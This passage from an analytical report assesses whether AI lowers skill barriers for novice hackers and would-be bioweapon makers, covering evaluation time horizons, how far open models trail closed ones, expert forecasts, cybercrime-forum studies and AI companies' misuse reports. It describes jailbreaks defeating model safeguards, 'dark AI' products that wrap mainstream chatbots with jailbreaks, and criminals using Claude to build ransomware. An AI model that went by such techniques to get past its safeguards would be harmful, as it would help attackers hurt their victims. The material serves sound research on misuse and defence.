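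These tiers match what people mean by a skill barrier more closely than hours do. If a model solves a practitioner-level task, somebody without a practitioner's years of experience may be able to get the result. But the tiers describe who could do the work unaided, and a person directing a model needs other skills. Even the lowest tier assumes a technical background, so a complete beginner would fall below the scale.

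Setting the goal seems to take little expertise when somebody has already chosen the target. In RAND's rerun of its hacking trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave agents prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the agents solved everything. Outside a test, the attacker must also decide which systems are worth attacking and what to do once inside, and a time horizon covers neither decision.

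How much it helps to notice errors depends on how the failures behind a model's time horizon are spread across tasks. A model with a 50% success rate might have an even chance at every task, in which case five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Or it might always solve half the tasks and never solve the others, which would make retrying useless. GPT-5.5's results on AISI's six long tasks are closer to the second pattern. It never failed at five of them, and it became fully reliable on the sixth when AISI removed the token cap. A user in that position needs a larger token budget more than extra attempts or skill at spotting mistakes.

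Novices can catch their mistakes unusually easily in hacking, because they can often see whether an attack has worked. Someone who follows bad advice about assembling DNA may not find out for weeks. However, a novice hacker may not notice signs that a defender has spotted the attack, and this mistake doesn't affect the results of a test without defenders.

Computing is cheap compared with expert labour. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 at list prices. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same 20-hour job. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a harder and more realistic problem, in which an open model produced a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing. Few criminals would be deterred by that price, although a curious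 teenager would be.

Spending more on tokens can also make up for a lack of skill. AISI found that increasing the budget from ten million to 100 million tokens improved performance on its simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. The assumptions needed to infer what a novice can do with AI from expert hours therefore look fairly safe for practice targets, but they are much weaker for a real victim with people monitoring the network.

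### How far open models trail

A novice may also have to get past the developer's safeguards, unless an open model is capable enough for the task. The developer of an open model can't monitor or withdraw the copies that people download. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a rough estimate of how long a new capability stays under its developer's control. The developer can lose that control sooner if someone defeats a closed model's safeguards.

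AISI estimated the lag by matching each open model to the closed model that scored about the same and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks in all four skill tiers, but on simulated networks it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The research group Epoch AI instead combines about fifteen sets of hacking tasks into one index, as explained in its *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used that index to place Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3.

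| Measured by | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of about half a year fits most of these estimates. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 40% as long as the best closed model can. The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for AI in general, where Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026. It isn't clear whether the hacking lag is still shrinking. AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

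In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on software by itself. Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to do this. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in the comparison, although they cite a US government assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking. Their account is compatible with Barry's longer lag, because a model can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview but perform less well.

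Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, most clearly shows the difference between completing a task once and completing it reliably. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. On the 32 steps of The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

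Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern on another set of long attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on this set. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, followed within months, but the closed models remained much more reliable. A success rate of one in ten is useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker who gets only one chance before the defenders react needs a more reliable model, and so has to wait longer for an open one.

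The lag is partly by choice. In October, Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). A low score for that model therefore doesn't show that Moonshot couldn't build a model that was better at hacking. A skilled group might train the ability back in. A novice probably couldn't, but could download an altered copy if someone published one. Novices are unlikely to own the hardware for a model of this size (about three trillion parameters), so most would rent access from a hosting company, which can still watch for abuse.

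### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Researchers can easily collect experts' predictions but usually struggle to check them. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners was a rare chance to do so. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the panel consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

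| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Some of these misses are clearer than others. With only nine finishers in the trial, the data are compatible with true completion rates of up to about 15% for the controls and 13% for the AI users. The panel's forecast of 12% for the controls could therefore be right, but its 27% for the AI users was much too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% was above the range.

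The virologists did worst overall, mostly because they badly overestimated how many novices could do the work without AI. The techniques may have become routine for them. Their view of AI's effect contributed less to the error. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. In reflections that METR published, Righetti says that the completion rate without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that the trial's measurement of it will help people interpret later results.

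The ranking of the groups is less certain than it looks, because the virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's (P = 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the controls). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the panel, the three medians kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples. One trial is too little evidence to conclude that superforecasters understand laboratory work better than virologists.

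Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the result. They expected 7% of AI users to finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range measures how much the forecasters agreed, and a new trial could easily fall outside it by luck, since with 77 AI users the only result within it is exactly five finishers. The 7% forecast may also be too low, because the forecasters answered before SecureBio and RAND found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the AI group back.

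### Forecasts of an epidemic

The same panel estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

When forecasts differ this much, the median can leave out most of the expected harm. Suppose five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%, but their average is nearly 1.3%, and the highest forecast accounts for almost four-fifths of that average. A government that sets policy by the median in effect assumes that the highest forecast is wrong.

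The trial's result moved the forecasts only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median that fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, though the middle half of their first estimates still spanned a factor of more than 70.

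Parry and colleagues also asked how different results from a future trial would change the estimates. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of AI users succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did while controls stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if half did. These points lie almost on a straight line, which gives a risk of about 0.2% when extended back to zero success. Medians from a divided panel needn't reflect any one person's reasoning, but the pattern suggests that the panel attributed around two-thirds of the 0.3% risk to causes that don't depend on novices using AI. Laboratory accidents and trained attackers are obvious candidates.

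This helps explain why a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the forecast risk. The panel saw a much stronger link between the trial's tasks and the ability to construct an influenza virus, and it lowered its forecasts of that ability by more. Being able to make a virus does not mean that someone will try, or that an attempt will cause an epidemic.

Nobody will be able to check most of these outbreak forecasts. If 2028 passes without a disaster, forecasts of 0.005% and 1% will both look right. Participants agreed noticeably more in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved towards the group.

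Where forecasts can be checked, experts have tended to underestimate the models and overestimate what beginners would do with them. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on standard tests have exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. Results like those on the Virology Capabilities Test, where models now outscore specialists, made large uplift in the laboratory seem likely. In hacking, AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and new models beat that trend too. AISI had offered the trend as a description of past progress, but anyone who used it as a forecast would have expected too little. Even an expert who correctly predicts the next model's test score can still be wrong about how much the model will help a person.

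### Risk models built from experts' estimates

Risk modellers break such questions into parts. Murray and colleagues' cyber risk model divides a particular attack scenario into quantities such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. The modellers estimate each quantity for a world without AI, then estimate how it would change if an AI model reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. They combine the results into an estimate of harm.

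The human panel used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The panel's estimate of added risk could be more than ten times as high as the one from language models playing the experts. Several smaller disagreements can combine to produce a gap of that size. If two panels differ by a factor of 1.8 on each of four quantities that are multiplied together, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of about 10.5.

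Forecasters of the laboratory trial misjudged how test scores translate into an attacker's success. Experts must make the same judgement repeatedly for the model, which multiplies their answers, so a shared bias can become much larger. If they all overestimate AI's help by 50% at each of three stages, the final figure is more than three times too high.

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the separate estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verdict of "high risk" does not. This is the best reason to build such a model, because researchers can then replace the guesses with evidence one at a time. A trial can measure the chance of success on a proxy task, and AISI's cost figures can approximate the price of an attempt. The estimate of how many people make attempts is harder to replace, because a trial with volunteers can't measure it and experts on hacking tools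 have no special knowledge of how many beginners use them.

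## What cybercrime forums show about beginners using AI

Nobody knows how many beginners are trying to commit crimes with AI, but some ask for help on online forums where researchers can read their posts. People use these forums to trade hacking tools, stolen data and fraud methods, and both newcomers and experienced criminals take part. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for signs that AI was helping either group. They released their first results in March 2026, using data up to December 2025, and later added threads up to July 2026. They concluded that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier for newcomers and that it mostly saved time for people who could already code.

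### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The archive, CrimeBB, belongs to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 matching threads (a first post and its replies) that began between November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. A single matching post was enough to include a thread, and "model" and "prompt" have many other meanings, so this total doesn't measure how many people were using AI.

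The researchers then used a topic model, software that groups threads with similar wording. It produced 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and none of the 11 had more than 100 threads in a month. But when the researchers checked the model against six boards devoted to AI, it had left 43.7% of the threads without a topic, so its counts are better for following trends than for judging how much people talk about AI.

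The researchers also used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to label every thread. One label was for people who said AI had helped them overcome a barrier, which is close to what one would count to measure AI's effect on skill barriers. The model applied it to 106 threads. When the researchers read the threads, about 80% of those the model had picked out were relevant, but the specific labels were almost always wrong. The figure of 106 is therefore unusable, and the study has no count of beginners whom AI helped.

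The study's conclusions rest mainly on two people's reading of 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and the language model had flagged the other 2,603. The flagged threads were mostly about AI-assisted coding because the researchers had told the model to look for it. In the 600 threads the readers chose, other uses of AI were far more common than coding.

Reading a sample shows what is typical but can miss rare successes. If one thread in 1,000 described a beginner who used AI to do something they couldn't do before, a random sample of 600 would include no such thread more than half the time. The flagged threads partly make up for this, and one researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

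### Who found AI useful

Skilled users had the most to gain. They used chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages or copying code from reference pages, though checking the results took up some of the time they saved. One user had tried ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Many of these success stories came from lawful jobs and hobbies.

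Beginners got much less out of AI. Experienced members kept telling them that they wouldn't know what to ask unless they understood a program well enough to see which part had broken. When one user posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware from antivirus software, another joked that it would make security analysts' jobs easy. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to make malware meaningfully harder to detect. Most people who wanted a criminal tool still used a ready-made script, which they could buy, or get for free once it had become less effective.

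This looks like skill multiplying, whereas RAND's hacking trial found hints of skill levelling on its easiest attack chain. Without AI, RAND's control group had to search the internet for a way into an unfamiliar system, while a forum newcomer can get a finished program and ask other members how to use it. The same chatbot could therefore produce uplift over internet search but none over what the forum already provides.

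Newcomers also come to forums for company and reputation, which a chatbot can't provide. Members complained about AI-written posts, and one said anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot could do so elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues argue that this social side of learning limits the value of AI as a private hacking instructor. Their argument is plausible for people who want to become hackers, but less so for those who only want money.

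The advice that only skilled people benefit from AI also warrants caution because the experts who give it to beginners are defending their own standing, though they may be right. Forum members gain status from technical skill, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as trying to protect its importance as AI spreads.

### WormGPT and its imitators

"Dark AI" chatbots attracted the most press attention of any forum product. Sellers advertised them as free of safeguards and often as specially trained for crime. The best known, WormGPT, launched in March 2023, according to *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a report by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro. New products appeared on most of the major forums until late 2024.

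Hughes and colleagues found plenty of curiosity about these products but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. Most posts asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. People who had tried the tools said the tools didn't produce usable code without expert guidance. When one much-publicised product closed, users who said they were its developers admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said anyone could get the same results or better with a well-known *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

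Discussion of dark AI has declined since early 2024, and WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Forum users turned instead to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots.

More exclusive forums show a similar pattern. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) studied 163 conversations from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, some of which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, WormGPT accounted for 26% of the mentions of criminal AI products and FraudGPT for 18%. Many products just passed requests to a mainstream model along with a jailbreak. Buyers argued about the products' quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed.

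Sellers could also mislead buyers about their products. Xanthorox, at $300 a month, supposedly ran an uncensored model on its own computers, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that it relied on mainstream models from companies such as Google. A beginner who pays for such a service avoids having to find a jailbreak, so the price reflects how inconvenient the safeguards are and is weak evidence of how much hacking skill the product can replace.

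Sellers still offer AI tools for crime. In September 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found Luciferus, a new subscription service that could generate malware. Three months earlier, *Infosecurity Europe* (Muncaster, 2026) covered a claim by Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon that AI crime tools were surging on the dark web. Advertisements for these tools show that sellers expect to find customers, but not that the tools let customers do anything new.

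### Safeguards as friction

Forum users' complaints are the clearest evidence that safeguards affect criminals. Early jailbreaks had worked well, but from late 2024 users found new ones harder to get, and most stopped working within days or a week. Some recommended DeepSeek, a Chinese model which they thought had weaker safeguards. Others moved to open models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes. They found these models slower, less capable and demanding to run.

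A jailbreak that stops working after a week is enough for somebody with one question, but not for somebody who wants to run thousands of automated accounts for months, because each failure stops the whole operation until someone finds a replacement. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards can limit large-scale crime even when determined individuals get past them. They also take the existence of paid services, such as one that sold fake nude images in 2023, as a sign that most customers couldn't get the same thing from an ordinary chatbot.

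This is good evidence that the safeguards inconvenience users, but it doesn't show how much crime they prevented. Nobody could observe the same forums without the safeguards, and a beginner who gives up on a jailbreak may buy a script instead. The finding about open models is also dated. By September 2026, the open model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks by itself, so a user who switches to an open model loses less capability than in 2024.

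### Why cheaper coding changed little

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI has had a weak effect on beginners because a lack of technical skill was rarely what held them back. In the 1980s, a few skilled enthusiasts wrote their own tools. Later, hackers sold tools that were hard to use, and customers paid for help using them. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and sell the result, which became crime-as-a-service. By the time chatbots arrived, a person with almost no technical skill could already rent most of what a common cybercrime required.

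The remaining work is mostly administration, such as managing accounts, finding customers, avoiding bans and turning the proceeds into usable money. A chatbot that writes code doesn't remove these obstacles. Hughes and colleagues place them within a six-part account of criminal innovation from *Silicon den*, in which Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. That team introduced the idea on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2021), noting that criminals, unlike legal start-ups, can't raise investment and so have to fund new products from their profits.

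The table applies the six parts to a common scheme on the forums, in which people fill websites with AI-written text to earn advertising money. Much of this is closer to spam than to serious crime.

| Part of the account | What it covers | AI-written websites |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What makes the scheme possible | Cheap text, and advertisers who pay for visitors |
| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources needed to start | Low, because website templates are ready-made |
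| Pathways to scale | Ways to grow beyond an experiment | Turning a copied directory into hundreds of pages |
| Bottlenecks | What slows growth | Editing the text so that search engines don't downgrade it |
| Weak defence | Why others fail to stop it | AI text is harder to recognise as a repeated pattern |
| Saturation | What finally limits growth | Too many sites, while chatbots and AI summaries take away visitors |

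Skill is only one of the barriers to entry, and barriers to entry are only one of the six parts.

The argument that skill is rarely the bottleneck is convincing for crimes that people already sell as a service. It is weaker for crimes that need new technical work on each victim, such as breaking into a company's network, because no ready-made script works on every network. A beginner who wants to get into a hospital's records could gain a lot from an AI agent that adapts to what it finds.

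### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI spread furthest in schemes that already depended on automation and earned very little from each attempt. Forum users used AI to write blogs, e-books and posts for fake social media accounts. They often made no more than a few hundred dollars a week and still edited the text by hand.

These schemes suit AI because the text or picture is the product. A clumsy sentence does little harm to a spam blog, while one wrong line can stop a program from running. The main effect is that the same person can now produce far more.

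Producing more spam doesn't necessarily increase profit. Suppose 1,000 spam sites share $100,000 a month in advertising revenue, or $100 each. If AI triples the number of sites while Google's AI summaries reduce the total to $80,000, each site earns about $27. An operator then needs nearly four sites to earn what one used to. Forum users had been complaining about falling income since 2024, and many responded by producing even more spam.

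Romance fraud followed a similar course. Long before chatbots, forum users posed as someone else and sold sexual conversations, using packs of ready-made pictures and video. AI let them write to more people at once, or send a few victims more convincing material. In early 2025 one seller claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and sometimes hold live deepfake video calls, after paying for a computer and software. Another user guessed that if 5,000 people copied a popular scheme that used an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

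Forum users also thought AI was reducing the number of potential victims, because some lonely people now talked to chatbots and others had become suspicious of anything automated. Some members recommended going back to human conversation and charging more for it.

Forum users said little about deepfakes in corporate fraud beyond discussing news stories. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit this fraud elsewhere, so their conclusion about low-skilled users can't be extended to organised scam businesses.

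### Coding assistants became ordinary in 2026

In January 2026 forum users began using Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate software companies. Most wanted ordinary programs to support an illegal business, and few discussed code specific to cybercrime. They used agents mostly for dull maintenance work and running bots. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful without expertise, and people who had finished a project often complained that they couldn't make money from it.

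Complaints on a forum can rise even if beginners are succeeding more often, because people who fail have a reason to ask for help, and more people may be trying. Suppose 100 beginners try AI coding, 10% succeed, and a third of the rest complain, giving 10 successes and 30 complaints. If 1,000 people then try, 30% succeed, and a third of the rest still complain, there are 300 successes and about 233 complaints. The forum would have nearly eight times as many complaints, although the success rate had tripled.

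Forum users' reports that freelance coding work was drying up and prices were falling suggest that AI did lower the barrier to ordinary programming. In late 2025, one user was already blaming newcomers who built a few projects with AI and then advertised themselves as experienced developers. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reported similar fears from a Sophos analysis of underground forums. If customers can now write their own software or hire a cheaper beginner, programming skill has become less scarce. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that few people made more money, since competition can cancel out any increase in earnings.

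The evidence for 2026 is also more limited than for earlier years. By July the collection had grown to 175,290 threads. It was growing by about 11,000 a month, up from an earlier average of about 2,600, though changes in what the archive collected may explain part of this. For the update, the researchers read only 575 threads, 548 of which the language model had flagged. Selecting threads this way is reasonable for finding people who talk about AI coding, but it gives a poor estimate of how common their experiences are.

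In the same months, RAND's agents solved all of RAND's hacking challenges with prompts that contained no security knowledge. Forum users could have bought similar agents, yet researchers studying the forums found little sign of anyone using them to hack. Perhaps few had tried, or real targets were harder, or those who succeeded had no reason to post about it.

### Mentions of AI on Dread

A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026), counted mentions of AI at each stage of fraud. It covered nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum reached through the anonymity network Tor. The researchers searched 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots, deepfake tools and products such as WormGPT.

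Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, or 0.30% of the total. The one community devoted to hacking accounted for 62% of them.

| Purpose of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
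| Carrying out fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two communities are small, so they would have few mentions even if their members were as interested in AI as members of the other groups. At the combined rate of the three groups above them in the table, they would have had about 25. They had eight, which is fewer than their size explains, but this difference is based on very few posts.

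Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that criminals have adopted AI quickly in the communities that share knowledge and hardly at all in those that carry out fraud. They write that AI "saturates" the knowledge-sharing communities, but only about 1% of posts in one of them and less than 0.2% in the others mention it. Mentions did rise after the release of ChatGPT, from about one a month to nearly 30.

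However, mentions of AI are a poor measure of its use. A fraudster who used a chatbot to write to a bank in fluent English has no reason to mention it when he later asks how to launder the money. Hacking communities exist to discuss software, and a single argument about whether AI will replace hackers can produce dozens of mentions without anyone using it for a crime.

Mentions of AI could even fall as use increases, because people may rarely mention it once it is routine. In the hacking community, posts about AI attracted no more comments than other posts. In the communities for stolen card data, where AI was a rarer subject, posts about it received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues think this shows that AI is a novelty in some places and routine in others.

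Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined. They interpret this decline as a sign that the method worked and people no longer needed advice, but they interpret a decline in talk about dark AI as a sign of failure. The counts alone couldn't have distinguished the two cases, but the posts themselves describe articles that made money and chatbots that disappointed, so both interpretations may be right.

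### What silence can show

The case that AI has done little for beginners depends heavily on what researchers looked for and didn't find. Successful criminals have good reasons to keep quiet, including competition and the police. Studies of open forums also miss closed groups. *Cybercrime moves into the mainstream* (Sandle, 2026) reported in August that criminals were increasingly turning to the messaging service Telegram.

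A lot of conversation happens outside forums. In November 2025, Flare, the company that supplied Dupont and colleagues' data, collected about 150,000 posts a day from forums and marketplaces. It also collected more than 240 million messages from Telegram channels. Even if that figure covers the whole month, it is over 50 times the number of posts collected that month, though many of the messages may be advertisements or spam.

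Hughes and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but argue that a working method rarely stays private. Someone usually starts selling it or writes a guide to gain a reputation, as happened with earlier criminal tools. If AI were giving beginners new abilities, the researchers would expect a secondary market in tools, tutorials and custom services. They did find people trading chatbot accounts, jailbreaks and advice about AI-written blogs, so their method can detect adoption when people talk about it.

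A simple calculation shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is helping many beginners. They expect an 80% chance of a visible market on the forums if it is, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Finding no market then lowers their estimate from 50% to 18%. But if successful users would leave a visible market only 30% of the time, rather than 80%, finding none lowers the estimate only to 44%.

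There is good reason to think a visible market has become less likely. Earlier criminal tools needed a criminal seller, whereas an AI coding agent is a legal product with its own instructions and customer support. Hughes and colleagues observed this when forum users asked for bots that could browse websites like a person. Others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents, and no local market developed, which was a sign that the ordinary products already worked.

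Criminals have only access to AI left to sell. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) described an economy in which criminals share prompts, tools and accounts and seldom build their own AI. ReliaQuest, another security company, says this is because an effective AI hacking tool is expensive to build and still unreliable. Hughes and colleagues also saw rising demand in 2026 for "skills", packaged instructions that an agent follows to do a particular job. If beginners start buying these packages for specific attacks, that would be the kind of secondary market the researchers had expected.

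The lack of reported successes is therefore fairly strong evidence about 2023 to 2025, when a beginner who wanted to use a chatbot for crime needed jailbreaks, advice and a lot of patience. It is weaker evidence about 2026. Interviews with forum members, which Hughes and colleagues recommend, might reveal some private successes, and AI companies' records of misuse cover some people who never post.

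### Has the barrier collapsed?

Security companies often describe a much larger change. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that "the barrier to entry has collapsed" and that criminal AI has moved from experiments to an industrial scale. Their employer sells protection against the threats they describe, so it benefits when customers worry. Dupont and colleagues complain of a wider habit of exaggeration. They cite a report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Security professionals quickly discredited the claim.

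The details of the Trend Micro report are more cautious than its headline claims. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect gradual improvement in 2026. They doubt that malware which asks a chatbot for new code during an attack will become common, because the AI company can cut off its access. These judgements are more credible because they come from a company that benefits when people are alarmed. Ciancaglini and Sancho also largely agree with the academic researchers that criminals depend on mainstream models and that most dark AI products are repackaged versions of those models.

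The disagreement is mainly about what "entry" means. Ciancaglini and Sancho show that almost anyone can now obtain AI tools, some of them free, and their strongest examples are deepfakes. For hacking, they present products and malware samples but don't measure what beginners achieve with them. Someone who rents a jailbroken chatbot may still be unable to break into anything. Hughes and colleagues looked for people getting results, which is closer to the definition of a skill barrier, although they could see only what people chose to post.

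Some of the concern comes from people with nothing to sell. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a joint report with the Alan Turing Institute, which found that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in areas such as financial crime. This is compatible with the forum studies, since Hughes and colleagues also saw the most uptake in fraud. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, Hughes and colleagues told industry "don't panic yet". They were more worried that companies would adopt badly secured AI systems that even an unskilled attacker could exploit.

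*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026), a security practitioner's essay from October, also raises the possibility that an AI agent could increase crime by working through stolen passwords that criminals don't have time to use, even if it never wrote better malware than a forum's free scripts. Before the 2016 breach of the taxi company Uber, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords. They had bought the technical skill they lacked, as Hughes and colleagues would predict. The script found more than 100,000 passwords that worked, but the pair had used only two sets by the time the police arrested them.

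## Misuse cases reported by AI companies

A company that runs a commercial chatbot can often see what criminals ask it for, including successful criminals who may never post on a forum. Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of misuse they have found and stopped. A few of the people described seem to have lacked the skills for what they did, but most were experienced criminals, scientists or state-backed groups who used AI to do familiar work faster.

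### How companies find and publish cases

AI companies discover some misuse through automated filters and some through tips. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a request that a filter blocked in May 2026, which sought help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of researchers unauthorised access to Claude. In another case, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

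Staff also look for misuse themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) credits one discovery to manual searching and another to Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude. OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of behaviour because a single message is rarely enough to identify misuse, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Even AI companies see only part of how their models are misused. Some business customers have contracts under which the company keeps no record of their conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may also use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. A company can see a user write propaganda, but it needs outside research to learn whether anyone read it.

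A published case usually includes a summary and a judgement about who the offender was. Some also include technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. The companies keep the conversations private, and the prompts printed in Anthropic's 2025 report, for instance, are simulated. Outsiders can therefore sometimes confirm that an operation existed, but they have to trust the company on the two facts that matter most for measuring a skill barrier: how much AI contributed and what the offender could have done without it.

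### People who seemed unable to do the work alone

The best-known novice in these reports is a British seller of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200 for ransomware and related tools. Anthropic concluded from the seller's use of Claude that they could not have programmed the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. The company considered the ransomware capable, but it could confirm only that the ransomware was for sale and documented no victims.

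Requests for help are weak evidence that someone lacks skill, because skilled programmers also hand over work they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. In the seller's case, the apparent need for help with routine faults makes a real lack of skill more likely, but outsiders can't read the conversations to judge.

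The seller also knew how to run an illegal shop and market it on several forums, skills many beginners lack. Customers could already buy ransomware from other people. If Anthropic's description of the seller is accurate, AI helped one person become a supplier. But it increased the harm only if the new ransomware was cheaper or better than what others sold, or reached people who would not have bought from them.

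North Korean workers have got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. North Korea used to put such workers through years of specialist training, but Anthropic found that those using Claude seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job, and according to public reporting some worked for Fortune 500 companies. This is a stronger example than the ransomware case because there is better evidence of success, since employers interviewed the workers and kept paying for their work.

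Still, Anthropic could not test what the workers could do alone, and its records over-represent the weakest. Suppose ten competent workers send 10 messages a day each and ten weak ones send 90 each. The weak workers are half the group but send 90% of the messages, so an investigator who read messages at random would think that nearly all the workers were weak. The scheme also existed before chatbots. AI seems to have let it use people with less training, which is skill levelling, but the case doesn't show that someone outside such an organisation could do the same.

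### Faster work by trained hackers

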